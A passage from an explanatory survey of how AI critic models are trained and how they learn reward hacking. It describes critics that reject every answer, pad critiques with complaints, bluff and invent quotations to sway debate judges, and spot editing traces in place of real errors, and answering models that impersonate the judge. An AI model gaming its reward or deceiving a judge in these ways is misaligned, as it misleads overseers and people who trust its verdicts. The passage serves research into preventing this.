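Shao and colleagues don't give their values for $n$, $m$ and $k$, so this example uses $n = 32$ and $k = 3$. If each analysis has a one-in-five chance of finding a real flaw, the proof gets a low label 97% of the time. If 2% of analyses of a sound proof invent a flaw that the meta-verifier accepts, the proof gets a low label only 2.6% of the time, compared with 48% if $k = 1$. However, with $k = 3$, another 45% of sound proofs would have one or two such analyses and be discarded or sent to an expert.

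Automatic labelling is least reliable for flaws that the critic almost never detects. If only one analysis in a hundred finds the error, all 32 analyses will miss it 72% of the time, and the faulty proof will get the label 1. Training on that label then teaches the critic to accept such errors. Running more analyses helps only if the critic sometimes detects the flaw.

This procedure replaced human annotation entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgements but give no figures. The procedure depends on a critic and a meta-verifier that had already learned from experts, so it shows only that human labelling can stop partway through training.

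### Learning from what programmers keep

People who use AI systems produce some labels without meaning to, for example when they accept or delete code. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used such decisions to train a critic for coding agents. The critic outputs scores rather than written critiques.

They divided 38,241 conversations with an agent into 151,837 segments, each running from a user's request to the point where the agent declared the work finished. Their main measure of success is code survival, the share of a segment's lines of code that remain in the final version the project accepts. Only 4% of the segments have a code survival label, because the researchers often couldn't trace a segment to code in an accepted change.

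To learn from the rest, they had OpenAI's o3 label every segment for 24 features, such as insufficient testing, misunderstood instructions or a frustrated user. Models proposed these features, and experts merged, split and refined them. A small model then learned to predict both the features and code survival.

The table shows how well different versions of this critic distinguish successful segments from unsuccessful ones. AUC is the probability that the critic scores a random success above a random failure, so 0.5 is chance. The last column shows how often the critic picked a successful attempt out of eight, on 148 benchmark problems that had both successful and failed attempts:

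| Training data | AUC on code survival | Successful picks |
|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 0.50 | 57.9% |
| Benchmark tasks with tests | 0.45 | 45.6% |
| Code survival | 0.65 | 63.6% |
| Code survival and the 24 features | 0.69 | 73.8% |

Success on benchmark tests did not predict which code programmers keep, so critics trained only on tests may not learn to judge this. The value of the features is less certain, because the result in the last row depends on counting a segment as successful only if all its code survives. With two other ways of using the survival figures, the AUC fell to 0.51 and 0.54.

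Real outcomes were also more useful than the critic's predictions of them for choosing training data. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a coding model on 3,673 segments chosen in different ways. The model solved 46.6% of benchmark tasks before this training, 46.2% after training on random segments, 47.8% after training on segments the critic had chosen, and 50.4% after training on segments whose code had survived completely.

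But code can also pass review because nobody noticed its flaws. If a reviewer misses the prefix bug in the file-access function, the function counts as a complete success.

### Essays, advice and research plans

An essay has no test suite, and a reference essay is of limited use because two good essays on the same question may reach different conclusions by different methods. Tampering is still possible, and McAleese and colleagues designed it with open-ended tasks in mind. A person could change a statistic in an essay or remove a warning from medical advice, but it is much harder to plant a weak argument that everyone would agree is weak.

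Critics for open-ended answers therefore still use human critiques. EnGRICH and the F1 method described earlier both start from thousands of them and train another model to extend the human judgements to answers without human critiques. A model can also judge whether a revision is better than the original, but the critic's training then depends on that model's preferences, because open-ended answers have no test to check the revision.

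Research plans are a partial exception, because someone can carry them out and check the results. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Less, Evolve More*, trained critics to predict whether a proposed change to a machine-learning program would improve its results, make no difference or make them worse. Running the programs provided about 28,000 labels. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the starting critiques, and for 24% of them it had to be given the outcome first, so some of the reasoning may be hindsight.

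The larger critic predicted 63.3% of the outcomes correctly, compared with 46.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This result is less impressive than it looks because a general-purpose reward model scored 58.1%, and that model's other results suggest that it predicted an improvement almost every time.

Even so, the critics helped decide which ideas to run. On 20 tasks that supplied no training data, the average score was 30.4 without a critic, 32.5 with an untrained 9-billion-parameter model as the critic, and 34.2 with the same model after training. Bai and colleagues also used a critic to reward a model for proposing good ideas, and ran experiments only when the critic was unsure, which allowed 2.75 times as many training updates for the same number of experiments.

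Developers can choose what people check in a similar way where no experiment is possible. In their review of "flawless" ChatGPT answers, McAleese and colleagues also tried starting with the answers whose critiques the reward model scored highest. Reviewers then found problems more often and saw fewer hallucinated flaws.

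## How do critics earn reward without finding real errors?

Ranking critiques by their reward-model scores works only as long as a high score means a good critique. Reinforcement learning tends to weaken this link because it strengthens whatever raises the score, and finding real errors is often not the easiest way to do that. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. For example, a critic may give a flawed proof the right score for an invented reason. In a related failure, a critic discourages or provokes changes regardless of the answer. A developer can work out most of the other loopholes from the reward before training.

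### Calling every answer wrong

Suppose a share $p$ of the training answers is flawed. Under a verdict reward of 1 or 0, a critic that rejects every answer without reading it earns $p$ on average. A critic that reads the answers, and rejects a share $r$ of the flawed ones and a share $f$ of the correct ones, earns

$$pr + (1-p)(1-f).$$

With $r = 0.7$ and $f = 0.1$, a critic that reads the answers earns 0.80 if half of them are flawed, compared with 0.50 for one that rejects everything. If 95% are flawed, as in a training set made almost entirely of tampered answers, reading earns 0.71 and rejecting everything earns 0.95.

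A critic maximises this reward by accepting an answer only when it is more likely right than wrong. If 95% of answers are flawed, the critic needs evidence that is more than 19 times as likely to appear in a correct answer as in a flawed one. If 75% are flawed, the evidence must be more than three times as likely, and if 50% are flawed, any evidence that favours correctness is enough.

GRPO makes the habit of rejecting correct answers hard to reverse, because it learns only from differences in reward within a group. If the critic accepts correct answers only 1% of the time, then in 92% of groups of eight critiques of a correct answer, every critique rejects the answer, so the critic learns nothing. Balancing the data from the start is therefore safer than adding correct answers after the critic has collapsed.

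Yang and colleagues at first trained their mathematics critic mostly on wrong solutions, and it collapsed in this way. The errors in those solutions were natural, but planted errors would create the same incentive. The team had also removed the KL penalty, which might otherwise have slowed the drift. After they balanced the data, the critic's F1 rose gradually during training.

Balancing a dataset in which 75% of the solutions are wrong requires discarding two thirds of the wrong ones or finding more correct ones. The original versions of tampered answers are one possible source of correct solutions, but some of them contain unnoticed bugs.

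A critic can object at a reasonable rate and still often object to correct steps. Xu and colleagues trained a model to judge each step of its own solutions, and they report no sign of reward hacking. The model flagged 21% of its final answers and 23% of its steps, close to the 19.1% of steps that the reference labels mark as wrong, so it was not simply objecting always or never. However, the step-by-step results described earlier imply that slightly more than half of the steps it flagged were correct.

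Similar collapses can occur without any labels. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) scores guesses about where the first error lies in each of several solutions. Guesses close to the truth usually scored well, but so did the useless guesses that every solution goes wrong at its first step or that none goes wrong at all. This is probably because a language model assigns high probability to almost any pattern shared by all the examples in its context. A correction to the score rules out both patterns, and changing the correction's strength did not significantly affect performance.

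Critics that always object do the most damage when the answering model gives in to them. *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains the answering model to resist. The model answers a science question, receives feedback randomly chosen to oppose, question or support its answer, and answers again. The reward is 1 for correcting a wrong answer, 0.6 for keeping a right one, −0.1 for staying wrong and −1 for abandoning a right answer. Because the tone of the feedback is random, the model can't succeed by changing its answer whenever it receives an objection.

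On three science benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy after feedback rose from 38.2% to 51.5%. Part of the gain may come from better first answers and from a separate model that decides the final answer. Rewarding only the correctness of the final answer achieved little. This training protects against a bad critic but does not improve the critic.

### Listing many complaints

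If the critic earns its reward for mentioning a known flaw, it can list complaints until one of them fits. Suppose each claim independently hits the flaw with probability $q = 0.2$. A single claim succeeds 20% of the time, but at least one of $n$ claims succeeds with probability

$$1 - (1-q)^n,$$

which is 67% for five claims and 89% for ten. With enough claims, a poor critic can earn almost as much as an excellent one.

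The obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty $c$ for every claim that misses. The expected reward is then

$$1 - (1-q)^n - c(1-q)n.$$

Each extra claim adds less than the last, because an earlier one may already have hit the flaw, while the expected penalty per claim stays the same. This gives a best length for each penalty. For $q = 0.2$:

| Penalty per miss | Best number of claims | Chance of naming the flaw | Expected misses |
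|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | approaches 100% | no limit |
| 0.05 | 8 | 83% | 6.4 |
| 0.10 | 5 | 67% | 4.0 |
| 0.15 | 3 | 49% | 2.4 |
| above 0.25 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The penalty shortens the critique without making the individual claims any better. At a penalty of 0.10, four out of five claims still miss. But the penalty does reward a critic for being more accurate. At 0.10, a critic whose claims hit half the time would write four claims and earn 0.74 on average, while the weaker critic earns at most 0.27 on average, by writing five. If the penalty is too high, the weaker critic stops making claims and has no successes to learn from.

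Deciding which of a critic's claims are false is harder, because the reference description leaves out real flaws that nobody inserted. To penalize false claims fairly, someone has to judge every claim, and researchers inserted errors largely to avoid that work.

Wang and colleagues, who reward critics for agreeing with human critiques, ran into this incentive twice. They first rewarded recall, which extra points can't lower, and the critic learned to make too many points. Its training reward rose while its benchmark results got worse.

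Recall over all the points, as computed by Gemini 2.5 Pro, had looked like the best available measure because it agreed with the hand labels on 46 of 49 critiques, more than any alternative. A measure can evidently be accurate on ordinary critiques and still fail once a critic is trained to maximise it.

Switching to F1 limited how many points a critic can list and still earn the bonus, which requires an F1 above 0.5. If the human made two core points and the critic covers both, the critic can list at most five points, so three of them can still match neither core point.

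After longer training with F1 and MetaRM (the model that predicts the reward where no human critique exists), the critic also learned to exploit the reward by repeating identical critiques. Its outputs became extremely long, and the reward for critique quality rose implausibly while the choices got worse.

Repeating a point can raise a critic's score. Suppose the critic makes two points, and only one matches one of the human's two. Precision and recall are both 1/2, so F1 is 0.5 and just misses the bonus. If the critic writes the matching point three times and the scoring model counts each copy, precision rises to 3/4 and F1 to 0.6.

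Wang and colleagues responded by telling the scoring model to check for repeated arguments first. They don't report how well this works on its own. Scoring critiques this way and updating MetaRM together lengthened each training step from 156 to 196 seconds for the smaller critic and from 655 to 766 seconds for the larger one.

A simpler remedy is to limit the number of claims directly. ECHO, which trains a critic alongside an agent, uses a prompt that allows one or two suggestions in a fixed format, and Li and colleagues report that this stabilises training. With $q = 0.2$, at least one of two guesses would succeed only 36% of the time. But the limit prevents a complete critique of an answer with three serious flaws, and the prompt also forbids praise, so the critic has to find fault even with excellent work. CriticGPT's search is more flexible because it weighs a bonus for length against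 the reward model's score.

### Persuading the judge

In debate training, one copy of a model answers a question, another copy criticises the answer, and a judge decides whether the answer is right. The answering model earns $r$, the share of the judge's votes in its favour, and the critic earns $1 - r$. The critic therefore gains whenever the judge rejects an answer, even a correct one.

Suppose 75% of the answers are correct. If the judge is never wrong, the critic can win at most 25% of the time. If forceful language makes the judge reject 40% of the correct answers, the critic's win rate rises by 30 percentage points, which is more than it could earn from real errors. The gap between what the critic can gain by misleading the judge and what it can gain by finding real errors grows as the answering model makes fewer mistakes.

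In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class both to answer competition-style mathematics problems and to critique answers. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model supplies the reward.) The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which voted eight times on each answer and was not trained. In early runs without a word limit, critiques became much longer and the critic won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add in a blog post with the same title that the answering model's accuracy collapsed.

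The researchers then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized any excess in proportion to its length. The limit applied only to the text the judge saw, so the critic could still reason privately at any length. All three limits kept the contest balanced, although critics allowed 150 words became more aggressive and occasionally dominated.

A length limit can make critiques less clear. A critic can explain the prefix bug in the file-access function in about 25 words, but it may need more than 150 to explain an error that depends on several steps of a proof. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the limit can keep a critic from giving details that would have helped the judge.

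Even with limits, the critics did not become honest. One version of the prompt told the critic to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. Early in training the critic often did, but by the end it rarely conceded anything. Another version told the critic to argue against every solution. The two critics ended up behaving the same way, pointing out steps that the answer had really skipped and quibbling about ambiguities in the question. Brown-Cohen and Kenton also describe critics using bold type, capital letters and demands that the judge reject a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw".

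When the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words, the critic relied mostly on bluffing. It made up quotations from the answer and falsely claimed that the answering model had misread the question. Letting the answering model rebut the critique helped the weakened judge stay accurate for longer, but made no difference with the standard judge.

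Debate still reduced reward hacking by the answering model, which was its purpose. Without a critic, the answering model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and it did so in about 90% of its answers less than a third of the way through training. The judge's verdicts became steadily less reliable, and accuracy peaked and then fell. With a critic, the verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed close to its peak.

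Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with a critic (74.7%) than without one (72.6%). Training on the known answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stability matters more in practice, because a developer without known answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton discard the critic after training and keep only the answering model. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues as strongly as possible regardless of the truth, and they accept that the critic may lie. This is reasonable if the goal is better answers, but it means a successful debate experiment doesn't produce a critic anyone should consult about their own code.

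In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) also found that answers improved while critiques got worse. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct to both write and critique solutions to competition mathematics problems, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The critic learned to attack every solution harshly, whether or not it had a flaw.

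In the version with two critic turns, the critic learned to say first that the solution looked correct, then call it wrong in its final turn, when the answering model could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions. A similar pattern developed more slowly with a stronger judge.

Even so, the answering model's accuracy kept rising. This is possible because training depends on differences in reward. If the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, the answering model still earns more reward on average for correct solutions, though most of them get none. The plotted results come from a single random seed, and the researchers describe them as signs of life.

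Wells and colleagues blame the design of the contest, in which the critic never gains from being honest and has the last word. They suggest penalising the critic heavily when the answering model can show that a critique is spurious, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time. They had not tested either idea when they wrote.

Rewarding the critic only when the judge reaches the *true* verdict would be more direct and would remove any reason to mislead. Kenton and colleagues tried this with fixed solutions and known answers. Progress was slow, perhaps because the judge's votes were noisy or rarely changed. The critic did learn to judge the solutions when its reward depended on its own verdict instead, so the difficulty was in getting the judge to agree. This method also requires labels, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

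Another option is not to train the critic. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) selects the best of many outputs instead of training. It found that optimising the answering model against a fixed critic worked about as well as optimising both, and that extra rounds of debate reduced exploitation of the judge. But selection can find only tricks the model already uses occasionally, whereas reinforcement learning can develop new ones. The fixed-critic result also conflicts with early runs by Kenton and colleagues, in which a fixed critic did no better than no critic.

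Critiques can help a judge when the critic has not been trained to win. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let untrained critics agree or disagree with answers to programming and logic problems. In three of five model pairings, judges accepted wrong answers 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often than when they heard only the answering model's defence. They rejected correct answers about as often in both conditions.

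The other two pairings showed no benefit. The critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and judges checked the work less once they had a critique. Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judge has to treat a critique as a claim to verify. With only five pairings, this is more a plausible hypothesis than an established rule. It suggests that developers could test, before training, whether the critic is more accurate than the judge and whether the judge verifies what the critic writes.

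Critics can't earn reward through persuasion when a program checks their claims. *RLAC* (2025) also sets a critic against an answering model, but an external validator supplies the ground truth. For the file-access function, a critic might have to name a path that the function should refuse, and running the function would show whether it does. On programming tasks, the method beat two earlier ones while using 9% of the training data. However, it needs a validator, which excludes many of the questions for which developers want debate.

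### Handing over the answer

Under a correction reward, the critic earns most when the answering model is most likely to revise successfully. Writing out the solution is often the surest way to do this. In the earlier problem, a car drives somewhere at 60 km/h and returns at 40. The critique "the average speed is 48 km/h" leads to a correct revision without explaining why 50 is wrong.

How tempting this is depends on three probabilities. Let $a$ be the chance that the critic can solve the problem itself, $f$ the chance that it finds the flaw, and $u$ the chance that the answering model makes the repair once it knows the flaw. If the answering model always copies a solution it receives, handing one over earns more whenever

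$$a > f u.$$

A critic that can solve 40% of the problems earns an average reward of 0.4 by giving the answering model its own answers. If it instead explains the flaws it finds, and it finds 60% of them and the answering model fixes half of those, it earns 0.3. The incentive to give away answers is therefore strongest when the answering model is bad at fixing flaws that are pointed out to it.

Whether it is a fault for a critic to solve each problem afresh depends on the critic's purpose. Someone who only wants correct programs may not care where the correction came from. But such a critic can't help with problems it can't solve, so it loses the hoped-for advantage that checking is easier than solving. A person deciding between two answers also learns little from a critic that just states a third.

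The usual precaution is to instruct the critic not to provide direct solutions, as Xie and colleagues do. This instruction is easy to add, but the reward encourages the critic to provide solutions anyway. The "Honest Broker" prompt is an example of how such a conflict between instruction and reward can end.

Models also ignore instructions of this kind when no reward encourages them to. Yang and colleagues told the model that wrote their training critiques to avoid phrases such as "correct answer", but in the example they print, the model ends by saying that the correct answer is 56. Their later training rewarded only verdicts, so the critic gained nothing from stating the answer, but it would gain from doing so under a correction reward.

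Xie and colleagues' main results include no direct measure of how often critiques reveal the solution. The closest measure is the similarity between the original and revised programs, which averaged 0.313 with the trained critic and 0.482 when the untrained model criticised its own work. Xie and colleagues interpret the lower similarity as greater willingness to recommend structural changes, but a critic that dictated new programs would also lower it.

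The critic's success with GPT-4o on CodeContests counts against the second reading. A critic that only passed on its own solutions would seldom have helped a model so much better at the task. This evidence is indirect, though, because training could also have improved the critic's own problem-solving.

To measure how often critiques earn reward by supplying the solution, a developer could give the answering model the question and the critique but not the original answer. A critique that contains the solution would work just as well, while "the carry in the second step is wrong" would be useless. The developer could subtract this success rate from the reward, but this would require generating and testing at least one more answer per critique. It would also lower the reward for some good critiques, because explaining why the slower leg of a trip counts for more would help even a model that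 hadn't seen the original answer.

In mathematics, it is easier to withhold the reward from any critique that contains the final answer. This fails when the error is in the last step, because explaining the error there nearly gives away the answer. Xu, Zhou and colleagues take the strictest approach, using feedback templates that contain no information about the task. This prevents leaks but also keeps the feedback from explaining an error.

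### Recognising the edit instead of the error

When errors are inserted, a critic can also learn to earn reward by looking for traces of the editing, such as a comment that no longer fits the code, instead of the error itself.

Suppose 80% of tampered answers contain such a trace and no clean answer does. In a training set with equal numbers of each, a critic that rejects only answers with a trace correctly judges every clean answer and 80% of the tampered ones, for an average verdict reward of 0.90. Natural errors have no such trace, so this critic would miss all of them in actual use.

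Balancing the training data with untouched answers discourages critics from rejecting everything, but it can create another shortcut. If every answer has been tampered with, a trace left by the tampering has no bearing on the verdict. Once the set includes untouched answers, the critic can use the trace to tell the two kinds apart.

The clean answers need the same kind of editing. A contractor could plant a bug in one copy of the file-access function and make a harmless change to another, such as renaming `file_path` or reordering two independent lines. If traces of editing are equally common in both halves of the training set, looking for them earns 0.50, no better than guessing. This roughly doubles the editing work, and someone has to check that the harmless edits don't introduce bugs.

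Automatic injectors make such pairs easier to produce, but they introduce a risk when one model writes the flawed versions and people or another model wrote the clean ones. In FormalRx, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the altered translations, while most of the correct ones came from an existing library.

The trained critic did well on planted errors but barely improved its verdicts on natural ones. It may have learned to recognise Claude's edits, though the other explanations given earlier would also fit. Having Claude also rewrite correct translations without changing their meaning would help to tell these explanations apart.

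Rewarding the explanation partly protects against critics that rely on traces of the edit. A critic can use a trace to find where the contractor changed something, but not to work out why the new line is wrong. To match the reference description of the prefix bug, it still has to mention directories such as "/safedir_other". McAleese and colleagues also used tamper classifiers to check CriticGPT's planted bugs and found no sign of a trace that a small model could exploit.

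That reassuring result applies only to one set of human edits and the classifiers of 2024. A stronger critic may detect subtler traces, so a developer would have to repeat the check for each new critic and each new way of planting errors. Testing the critic on natural errors is more reliable, because they contain no traces of insertion for it to exploit.
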